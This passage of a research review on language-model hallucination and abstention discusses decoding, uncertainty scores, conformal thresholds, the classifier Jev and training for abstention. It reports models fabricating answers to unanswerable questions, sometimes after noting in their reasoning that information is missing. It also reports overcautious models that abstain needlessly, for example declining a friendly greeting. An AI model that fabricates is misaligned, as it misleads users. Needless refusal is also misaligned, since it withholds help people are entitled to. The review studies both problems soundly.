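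Often the bank can't retrain the model, because it rents a hosted one whose weights it can't change. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, studied this situation for Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment. They compared five ways of changing the prompts they gave GPT-5, with 100 runs of each, and used GPT-5 to judge the replies. It rated the reply better than the one from the plain prompt in all 100 runs when they added structured data about the equipment, but in only 34 when they split the task into extracting facts and then writing them up. A reply that GPT-5 rates better isn't necessarily correct.

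### Repeatable, correct and abstaining

Changing decoding or adding checks can serve three aims that are easy to confuse. An operator may want the same reply to the same prompt every time, correct answers when the information is available, or an abstention when it isn't. If an analyst asks repeatedly about the missing bonus, a model that always answers "$1.2 million" is repeatable but wrong, so the analyst is better served by one that always answers "Unknown", even if its wording varies.

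Repeatability still has some value of its own. Freeman and colleagues point out that engineers will not rely on a system that usually diagnoses a problem correctly but gives a radically different and wrong explanation the next time someone asks. A bank has a similar need for repeatability when it has to reconstruct why it made a decision.

A model that answers questions accurately doesn't necessarily abstain when it should, so testing it only on answerable questions can miss its tendency to fabricate. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts in a single document, answering 91.5% and 90.2% of such questions correctly. But when the documents did not contain the answer, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated one 3.4% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B did so 49.5% of the time.

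### Why temperature zero can still give different replies

A language model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero, where it always takes the token with the highest logit. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

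The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets zero, because 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Each logit depends on many long sums, so adding their terms in a different order can change it slightly.

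A language model's answers to the same prompt can vary because the number of requests that the server handles together varies. The programs that do the arithmetic split up their sums differently for large and small batches to keep the processors busy. Customers can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them. A common explanation is that the parallel processors in a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this isn't the cause when a language model runs. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on such a chip, gave exactly the same result each time.

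The researchers then wrote programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out identical. These programs were slower, and even after some improvement, a test job with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Rounding can change a reply only where two tokens are almost tied. The training that Burchard and Halperin describe should help here, since it widens the gap between logits. However, a model that scores "Unknown" and a dollar sign almost equally could abstain when the server has little traffic and fabricate a figure when it is busy. Fixing the order of addition would make the reply consistent, but that reply could just as easily be the fabricated figure.

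### What temperature does to fabrication

Roig, who works for Kamiwaza AI, tested the effect of temperature on a very large scale. His software fills a database with made-up facts and then writes documents from it using templates. The right answer to every question is therefore known in advance, and no language model writes the documents or grades the replies. Because the facts are made up, a model can't answer from memory.

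Some questions ask for a fact from one document, and others require the model to combine information from several. The rest have no answer because they ask about something that appears nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out, as with the missing bonus.

Roig ran 35 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on collections of documents 32,000 tokens long. He also ran 26 of them on 128,000 tokens and 11 on 200,000. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0), and the study used 172 billion tokens in total. The next table shows how often each temperature gave the best result across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

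| Measure | Zero was best | A higher temperature was best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Questions about one document | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Questions that combine documents | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |
| Fabrication | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

The last row is no reason to raise the temperature, although Roig concludes from it that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. The row compares temperature zero with three higher settings, so if temperature made no difference, one of the higher settings would win about 75% of the time. They won only 53%, so zero did better than chance on fabrication too.

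The effect was also small. For each model at 32,000 tokens, one can compare the fabrication rate at the setting with the best overall accuracy and at the setting with the least fabrication. The median difference was 0.2 percentage points and the largest was 3.5. The differences between models were far larger, as were some of the differences between document lengths. These are the lowest rates that some of the models reached at any setting:

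| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.51% | 30.62% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 1.19%, while the median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the unanswerable questions even with the shortest documents. Model size predicted performance poorly, as Qwen3 Next, which uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, did far better than the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

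A bank would therefore reduce fabrications more by switching models or giving the model shorter excerpts than by adjusting the temperature. But a shorter excerpt may omit the page with the answer, which would make the question unanswerable.

One clear drawback of temperature zero was that, with long documents, some models more often repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. GLM 4.7 did this in 2.59% of its replies at temperature zero and 0.05% at a temperature of 1. Llama 3.1 8B, at 128,000 tokens, did it in 14% of replies at temperature zero and 2% at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding cannot stop repeating once the next repetition is always the most probable continuation, while random sampling eventually will. Looping replies are easy to detect, though, and software can retry them at a higher temperature.

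The study leaves out proprietary models, its documents are all in English, and nobody has repeated it with a different method. But its temperature results are consistent with other work. Temperature mattered little on the HalluHard benchmark, and a clinical study by Omar and colleagues (2025) found no significant benefit from setting it to zero. They gave six models 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a disease that does not exist, and counted how often the models accepted the detail and elaborated on it. A prompt asking for caution reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%. The temperature findings fit the softmax example, since temperature rescales the logits without changing their order.

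### Thresholds on token probabilities

An operator can adjust the temperature to change which reply the model gives, or leave the reply unchanged and decide whether to release it. One way to decide is to average the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens and withhold the reply if the average falls below a threshold. This needs no extra computation, but the provider has to make the probabilities available. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested 19 language-model services in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* and found that none returned usable probabilities.

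Even when token probabilities are available, they reflect the choice of words as well as the choice of answer. A model could put all its probability on a salary of $1.2 million but split it among "$1.2 million", "$1,200,000" and "1.2 million dollars", which would make each version look doubtful.

Semantic entropy avoids this, because it groups repeated replies by meaning before measuring their spread:

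SE = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

where p_k is the share of replies in group k. Suppose the analyst's question about the bonus produces ten replies. Five give $1.2 million in various wordings, three say "Unknown" and two give $900,000. The semantic entropy is 1.03, and an operator with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer. If all ten replies had given $1.2 million, it would be zero.

The method relies on a model giving varying answers when it lacks the necessary information. It also needs a temperature above zero, since greedy decoding removes most of the variation it measures. An operator can still show the user a greedy reply, but must also generate the extra samples.

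In finance, a model often repeats the same hallucinated answer when sampled several times, so semantic entropy misses it. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested the method at the bank BNY, mostly with ten replies per question at a temperature of 1. On synthetic financial summaries with easily confused names, all the sampled replies had the same meaning for 99% of the questions on which the model hallucinated. Their semantic entropy was therefore zero, as if the model had been certain and right. On deliberately ambiguous general questions, the share was 39%.

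The table shows the AUCs of some of their scores for detecting hallucinations by GPT-5.4. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Score | Finance and law questions | Financial summaries | Questions about a passage | Handwritten cheques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| Semantic entropy with degrees of similarity | 0.538 | 0.750 | 0.549 | 0.774 |
| Token uncertainty across all replies | 0.721 | 0.560 | 0.745 | 0.812 |
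| Classifier trained on both signals | 0.713 | 0.516 | 0.678 | 0.802 |

Standard semantic entropy was useless on all four tasks. A version that measures how similar the replies are, instead of sorting them into groups, did much better on financial summaries and cheques. Token uncertainty did better on the other two tasks, and it can sometimes expose an error that the model repeats every time. But depending on the task, 21% to 56% of the hallucinations that the model repeated in every sample had lower token uncertainty than a typical sound answer.

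Pawar and colleagues found no method that was best in every case. The test sets had at most 200 questions each, and no method was clearly ahead of all the others on any of them. An operator would have to compare the methods on its own questions, and repeat the comparison after changing the model.

### Conformal guarantees

All these scores leave the operator to choose a threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing one that limits the error rate, whatever score the operator uses. To limit fabrication, the operator collects n unanswerable questions, runs the model on them and sorts the confidence scores of its replies from lowest to highest. (An abstention gets the lowest possible score.) If α is the highest acceptable fabrication rate, the threshold is the score in position

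k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. From then on, the software releases an answer only if its score is above the threshold.

With 999 questions and a limit of 1%, k is 990. A new unanswerable question is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, and only ten of those are above the threshold. So the chance that the model answers it is at most 1%. This holds even if the model is badly calibrated, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

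The guarantee requires the new question to come from the same source as the old ones. If the bank starts using a different kind of document, or the provider updates the model, the guarantee lapses until someone repeats the procedure. The guarantee is also an average, so a system could meet a limit of 1% overall while fabricating answers to 10% of questions about pensions, if pensions come up rarely enough. Strict limits also need a lot of data. To guarantee the 0.03% that Burchard and Halperin report, an operator would need at least 3,333 unanswerable questions. With fewer, k would be larger than n and the software could never release an answer.

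The guarantee does not cover how many good answers remain, which depends on how well the score separates them from fabrications. The next table gives rough estimates of how many remain under a 1% limit on fabrication, for a model that would otherwise answer everything. It assumes that the scores of good and fabricated answers follow bell curves of the same width.

| AUC of the score | Good answers released |
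|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.72 | 7% |
| 0.81 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 83% |

The scores that Pawar and colleagues tested were mostly between 0.5 and 0.8, so on their own they could meet such a limit only by withholding nearly every answer. Thresholds work best when added to a model already trained to abstain on most unanswerable questions. With short documents, Roig's better models fabricated answers to about 7% of these questions. To reduce this to 1%, the threshold has to stop only six out of every seven fabrications, and under the same assumptions a score with an AUC of 0.72 would release about 40% of the good answers instead of 7%.

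### Checks outside the model

Other checks compare the model's reply with the document or with known rules, regardless of the model's confidence. The simplest example is a text search for a quotation. A more elaborate method, logic-based validation, translates the document and the reply into formal statements and uses a program called a solver to determine how they relate logically.

Suppose a company's rules say that no bonus may exceed the executive's salary, and the report gives a salary of $900,000 but doesn't mention a bonus. If the model's answer is that the bonus was $1.2 million, the solver finds a contradiction and blocks it. An answer of $700,000 would cause no contradiction, even though that figure is also invented. The check must therefore release a figure only if it follows from the document. Neither "the bonus was $700,000" nor its negation follows from this report, so the system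 would replace the figure with "Unknown".

A solver doesn't make the kinds of mistakes language models make, and it can show the rule and the facts behind each decision. The weak point is translating the text into the solver's formal language. Rules on pay may be short enough for an expert to translate by hand, but a 200-page report is not. If a language model translates the report, it may misread a sentence or leave out a fact, and the solver will then apply valid logic to wrong premises.

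A second language model can also judge whether the document supports the reply. This is easier to set up and works for any subject, but the judge can share the first model's mistakes. Freeman and colleagues warn of circular approval when the same model writes and judges the reply. Shared mistakes also affect estimates of how well several checks work together. If one check catches 90% of fabrications, a rate of 7% falls to 0.7%. A second, equally good check would reduce it to 0.07% only if it also caught 90% of the fabrications that got past the first, and the most plausible fabrications are likely to get past both.

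### Restricting the output: Jev

Customers can also use a model that doesn't write text. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI released Jev, which answers only questions with a fixed set of possible replies. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes its three main question types. A Choice picks one of several named options, a Score rates something against a rubric, and a Noul gives the probability that a statement is true. Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI have since released similar products, according to Husain and Saha's *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (2026).

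Almeida (2026), who founded TypeSafe AI, writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev "can't" hallucinate, whereas models that generate text may produce anything. On its home page, the company promises "Zero Hallucinations" and advises customers to let their software act when Jev's confidence is high and ask for review when it is low.

In the bonus example, software could collect every dollar amount in the annual report and have Jev choose which one is the bonus, with "not stated" as a further option. Jev could not invent a figure, because it could return only an amount from the report or "not stated". Neely (2026), in *TypeSafe AI Jev*, writes that the absence of hallucinations becomes "close to a definitional guarantee" once a model can output only labels from a fixed list. But Jev could still return the salary instead of the bonus, and that answer would be in the right format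 but as false as an invented one.

Jev must also pick "not stated" when it should, and early medical results on this are poor. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) tested it on 1,373 examination questions, including 162 on which it should have chosen the option to abstain. It did so on only 10.5% of those 162. GPT-6 Sol, a much larger model that generates text, did no better, at 8.6%. The restriction on Jev's output prevented it from inventing answers, but it still selected answers without justification. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) compares 23 models on 15 medical datasets and also finds that Jev has limited ability to recognise when to abstain, although changing a question's format has little effect on its accuracy.

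Jev's confidence may not reveal such errors, because its confidence in a Choice measures how concentrated its probabilities are, and a model can concentrate them on the wrong option. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a study of legal questions, cites evidence that Jev's confidence can stay high when it has received no relevant information. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) describes an especially clear case, in which Jev was asked 400 times for the result of a fair die. It chose one every time, with an average probability of 83%, when the correct probability was about 17%. It was right 19% of the time.

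Results are better on ordinary questions, though they vary by task. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), from the University of Bonn, covers 37 datasets. According to the summary of its results in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), the probabilities for Choice questions were well calibrated, but those for yes-or-no questions needed an adjusted threshold. On a set of unfair clauses from terms of service, adjusting the threshold raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.75.

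Islam, an engineer at the software company Verne, tested Jev on sorting customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories. Jev was right 79.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 88.1%. It was right 97.5% of the time when its confidence was 1.0, as it was for 41% of the messages, but only 44% of the time when its confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7. To correct this, Islam rescaled the probabilities after the model had finished, using a temperature as in the softmax formula. Setting the temperature with only 50 labelled messages reduced the typical calibration error from 0.092 to 0.059.

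Rescaling can't fix the 6.2% of messages for which Jev gave the correct category a probability of exactly zero, because no threshold could recover that category. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026), which used Jev to code police reports of car crashes, notes a related problem. Jev reports probabilities to two decimal places, which limits their accuracy for rare events. A bank that wants to act only when the risk of error is below 0.1% can't distinguish such a risk from one of 0.4%, because both round to zero.

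An operator therefore has to check Jev's confidence separately for each task. Ibrahim and Zaki did this for 18 social science tasks. On the median task, Jev was right about 82% of the time when its confidence was at least 0.9. On one task, rating empathy in peer-support conversations, it was right 38% of the time at that confidence, and always giving the most common answer would have done about as well.

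Neely also objects to using Jev for regulated decisions because it gives no reasons. A model that generates text can write out its reasoning, which a reviewer can examine even though it is often not a faithful account of how the model reached the answer. With Jev, the reviewer sees only an option and some probabilities.

The low price makes up for some of this. Ibrahim and Zaki used Jev for the cases where it was confident and sent the rest to a large language model. The combination was at least as accurate as the language model alone, at a quarter to half of the cost. But the language model still gets the doubtful cases, and it can fabricate an answer.

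## Whether trained abstention transfers, and how many good answers it costs

A developer can train a model on unanswerable questions about annual reports but can't foresee every question customers will ask. A model that has learned only to reply "Unknown" when a report doesn't list a bonus may still fabricate a drug dose or a court ruling. Researchers disagree about how far abstention transfers to unfamiliar questions, partly because many tests contain only unanswerable questions, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on them.

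### What ordinary training does to abstention

Without special training, models abstain very unevenly. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had no known answer or rested on a false premise. Others were subjective, out of date or unclear, or lacked a necessary detail, like the question about the bonus. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained (100% minus its fabrication rate).

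That share ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Size made almost no difference, since Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion. (A small language model judged the replies and was right about 88% of a sample that people had labelled, so small differences mean little.)

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences made it abstain more on most kinds of unanswerable question. But on questions that lacked a necessary detail, it abstained less than the base model, and its abstention rate fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then reduced abstention further.

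Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, were worse at abstaining than the ordinary models they came from. Abstention fell by 24% on average in two comparisons, and it fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens made its answers more accurate but did not make it abstain more, and on one dataset it abstained less. The model often noted in its reasoning that something was missing, then gave a definite answer anyway.

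*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in reasoning models from six families. But reasoning doesn't always reduce abstention. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning switched on, especially on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. Training that rewards only answers is a more likely cause of reduced abstention than reasoning itself.

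### Adding unanswerable problems

If the problem comes from training only on answerable questions, a developer can mix in some that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tried this with about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of the problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model being trained didn't know the answer. The model earned one point for solving an answerable problem or abstaining on an unanswerable one, and nothing otherwise.

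Training on the original problems alone reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on a set of unanswerable word problems from 30% to 8%. The table compares this training with a version in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems, abstained | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% |
| Unanswerable factual questions, abstained | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% |
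| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% |
| Competition mathematics (AMC 2023), correct | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% |

The second row is the evidence for transfer. The factual questions come from the SelfAware dataset and include "where are all aliens located?", which has little in common with competition mathematics. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge.

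That claim is stronger than the results support. All the SelfAware questions in the test were unanswerable, and the only answerable questions were mathematical. The accuracy figures rule out blanket refusal in mathematics, but a model that had learned to solve mathematics problems and refuse most other questions would also score 99% on SelfAware. The share of unanswerable problems in the training data also needs tuning. A fourth model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed with a 10% share and needed 30%. With a 50% share, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 95% of unanswerable questions, but its average accuracy on answerable ones fell from about 55% to 45%.

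Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They trained models to answer questions about dates from a supplied passage, or to reply "No Answer". One example asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, when she had divorced in 1965. They then tested the models on three datasets that had nothing to do with dates. These are the shares of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained, worked out from the paper's counts:

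| Model | Passages (SQuAD) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Exams (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 13% | 3% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 83% | 15% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised fine-tuning | 69% | 18% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reinforcement learning | 1% | 2% | 3% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is hard to generalise. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it transferred fairly well to SQuAD, the only dataset that also supplies a passage, but needless abstentions there rose from 19 to 330. The untrained small model's 83% is not impressive either, because it also abstained needlessly 1,047 times.

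Reinforcement learning eliminated abstention, probably because of the mix of training questions. Only 12.4% of the questions in the easier set were unanswerable. A correct abstention earned 1 point and a perfect answer 2, so a model that always abstained would have averaged 0.12 points. When the researchers raised the unanswerable share to 50%, the average for constant abstention rose to 0.5 points, and the model began abstaining on every question. To beat that average, a model that answers everything must earn more than 1 point per answerable question, which a weak model may not manage early in training. Che and colleagues describe the same problem. Shi and colleagues' larger models avoided it on a half-unanswerable mix, presumably because they learned to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions early enough.

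Other results fall in between. After reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model in *Abstain-R1* (2026) abstained more in most of eight domains, while its accuracy on answerable questions held steady or improved slightly. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that a model trained to recognise when supplied documents contain too little evidence gave unsupported answers to 9.5% of unanswerable questions from outside its training data. A company whose users ask only about supplied documents has better reason to expect trained abstention to transfer than one whose users may ask anything.

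### Training on a single problem

The most surprising evidence for transfer comes from *AbstentionOPSD*, in which Li and Gu (2026) trained models on one problem. The models were asked what a 36-minute payphone call costs and were given the rate after the sixteenth minute, but not the rate before it.

Their method uses two copies of the same model. One copy gets an extra instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't, and its weights stay fixed. The other copy gets only the problem. It writes 32 replies at each of ten training steps, and training reduces the gap between the two copies' token probabilities:

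D = Σ_v p_v ln(p_v / q_v)

Here p_v is the probability that the copy in training assigns to token v, and q_v is the probability that the instructed copy assigns to it. Suppose the copy in training assigns 65% to a false figure and 35% to "Unknown", while the instructed copy assigns them 10% and 90%. D is then 0.89. It is zero when the two copies assign the same probabilities. The method needs no correct answers or labels.

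Li and Gu tested the models on 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and graduate-level science. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Version | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.1% | 47.8% |
| Original model with the instruction | 90.0% | 78.7% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 91.5% | 79.0% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 89.1% | 85.9% |

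The model trained on the payphone problem gave about 154 more correct abstentions and about ten fewer correct answers than the original model. Abstention on the unanswerable science questions nearly tripled, to 67.5%. In a control on the smaller Qwen3-4B, Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the problem and trained on that. The model abstained no more than before, which showed that the missing information was responsible for the effect. Five short problems with no mathematics worked nearly as well as the payphone problem.

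Most of the gain was already available from the instruction, which can be tried without any training. The method also can't help a model that doesn't follow the instruction, because it only teaches the model to behave as if the instruction were there. All the models were Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters. The choice of problem also matters. Qwen3-4B scored 87% overall with the payphone problem, but between 67% and 84% with six other single problems.

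### What the model registers before it answers

The model could probably already detect missing information, and training changed what it did next, since a single problem could hardly teach it to detect such gaps in history and science. To test this, Li and Gu trained simple classifiers on the original Qwen3-4B's internal activity to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The average AUC was 0.957, and the same classifiers scored 0.955 on the trained model. But when the model's reasoning stated that something was missing, it still gave an unsupported answer 42.7% of the time before training, compared with 4.5% after. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) had earlier described the same gap between what reasoning models detect and how they answer.

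Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the place where the signal gets lost. They gave ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of three datasets and read the logits just before the first token of the reply. Their measure is a margin:

Δ = z_c − z_a

Here z_c is the highest logit among tokens that would begin an answer, and z_a is the highest among tokens that would begin an abstention. In the original bonus example, the margin z_c − z_a is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, so greedy decoding answers with a number. The sign of the margin matched whether the model's full reply answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

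In every model and dataset, the margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average AUC of 0.81. But on average the margin was still zero or higher for 27% of unanswerable questions, so the models were set to answer them.

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. All these parts add their outputs to a running total, from which the model computes its logits. The margin is therefore a sum as well:

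Δ = κ + Σ_k v_k

where v_k is the contribution of part k, and κ collects a few remaining terms. To find the parts that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one a gate that could scale its output from full strength down to nothing. They left the model's weights alone and adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to open every gate, and separately to close every gate, and looked for gates that resisted.

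About 5% of the parts did so in a typical model. Those that push the model towards answering tend to sit in earlier layers than those that push it towards abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the push towards answering that has built up by then.

Amplifying the late parts to up to three times their normal strength reduced fabrication from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised needless abstention from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Some fabrication remained even at a thousand times normal strength. Amplification seems mostly to push the model towards abstaining in general. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar side effect. Strengthening an internal direction associated with abstention led models to abstain on 88% to 98% of several kinds of unanswerable question, but also on 64% to 90% of friendly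 openings to a conversation. One model replied to "Hey man, what's up?" that there was no prior conversation or context.

Nguyen and colleagues got much better results by training a small classifier on the parts' separate contributions to decide whether the model should answer. The classifier made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin, and reduced needless abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two datasets it had not seen, it improved on the margin with every model, by an average of 6.9 points.

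This suggests that training may only need to connect an existing signal to the reply, which would explain why small amounts of data can have broad effects. But the signal is imperfect, with an average AUC of 0.86 for the classifier. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for thresholds, a 1% limit on fabrication would leave only about 22% of the good answers.

The rule for deciding when to abstain may also transfer less well than the signal it relies on. In *You Only Pass Once* (2026), a small component trained on one dataset to answer or abstain had an AUC of 0.93 for abstention on another. But on new questions, one such component made the right decision 68.2% of the time overall, compared with 70.2% for the untrained model when the prompt offered abstention as an option.

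Most of this evidence concerns questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, though such answers may be harder to prevent. Fan and colleagues compared questions about invented artworks and research papers with questions about obscure real ones. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to hallucinate about the real ones, perhaps because a model that partly remembers a fact is more inclined to guess. Training a model to notice that information about a bonus is missing may therefore do little to stop it from fabricating details of a court case it partly remembers.

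### The price of fewer fabrications

Even if trained abstention transferred perfectly, a company might not want a more cautious model, because it would also decline some questions it could have answered correctly. Suppose a bank tests two models on 1,000 questions, of which 900 have answers.

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 855 | 700 |
| Wrong answers to answerable questions | 45 | 20 |
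| Abstentions on answerable questions | 0 | 180 |
| Fabricated answers | 20 | 1 |
| Abstentions on unanswerable questions | 80 | 99 |

Model B's fabrication rate is 1% and model A's is 20%. But model B also gives 155 fewer correct answers. It makes 21 errors in all, compared with 65, so it avoids 44. If each error costs as much as λ correct answers are worth, model B is better when

44λ > 155

or when λ is more than about 3.5. By the formula for penalties, this corresponds to a confidence threshold of 78%. One can see the same number directly in the answers. Model A answers 199 more questions than model B, and on balance these bring 155 correct answers and 44 errors, so they are 78% correct. A bank that would accept answers with a 78% chance of being right should choose model A, and one that wants 90% should choose model B.

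Which model is better depends on how often users ask unanswerable questions. If half the questions had no answer and each model's rates stayed the same, model B would be better whenever the harm from one error outweighed the benefit of 0.8 correct answers. If only 1% had no answer, the harm would have to outweigh the benefit of 5.8 correct answers. A test set with an unrealistic share of unanswerable questions can therefore lead to the wrong choice of model.

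A bank can't make this calculation for Burchard and Halperin's version of Nova Lite, because they report only its fabrication rate.

### Right, wrong and abstained in frontier models

The AA-Omniscience benchmark, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025), makes the comparison possible for leading models. It consists of difficult factual questions, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. TruthRL uses the same scoring rule, with a threshold of 50%. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored slightly above zero.

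A model's accuracy minus its score is its share of wrong answers, and the share left after right and wrong answers is mainly abstention. The next table shows these shares for four models from successive results in late 2025 and 2026. Figures in the first row come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and the rest come from Artificial Analysis. Rounding could shift the last two columns by about a point.

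| Model | Score | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

The most encouraging result here comes from Google's change from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro. Wrong answers fell by nearly half, and the share of correct answers did not fall. The newer model seems to have abstained mostly where the older one would have been wrong.

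The choice between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 is closer to the bank's problem. Fable gave 12 points more correct answers and about 2 points more wrong ones, so Gemini would be preferable only if an error cost roughly six correct answers. (With a difference of only 2 points in errors, rounding makes the six very approximate.)

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 54% of all questions and wrong on only 41%, but its hallucination rate is 41 out of the remaining 46, or about 89% (the published figure is 88%). The rate can also rise as a model improves. Fable 5.1's would be about 73%, but if the model learned the answers to every question it had abstained on, its rate would rise to 100% with the same number of errors. MiniCPM5-1B, which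 has only a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list at one point in 2026, at 1%. A model that small presumably knows very little and abstains on almost everything else.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced questions that had become too easy or had been public, so newer results aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the revised test, at 79%, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, close to the lowest. Argon must have been wrong on no more than about 4% of all questions. Its accuracy was at most 77%, because three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top places for accuracy, so it must have abstained on at least a fifth of the questions. Fable's accuracy figure doesn't separate errors from abstentions in the other 21%.

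Long answers are much less reliable. Fan and colleagues' benchmark contains 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each followed by two more questions in the same conversation. Models have to cite sources for their claims, and an automated judge reads the sources. Except in programming, where it counts whole replies, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims whose source does not exist or does not support them. These results are for models from late 2025:

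| Model | Law | Medicine | Average of four fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 74.0% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 85.6% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.2% | 30.2% |

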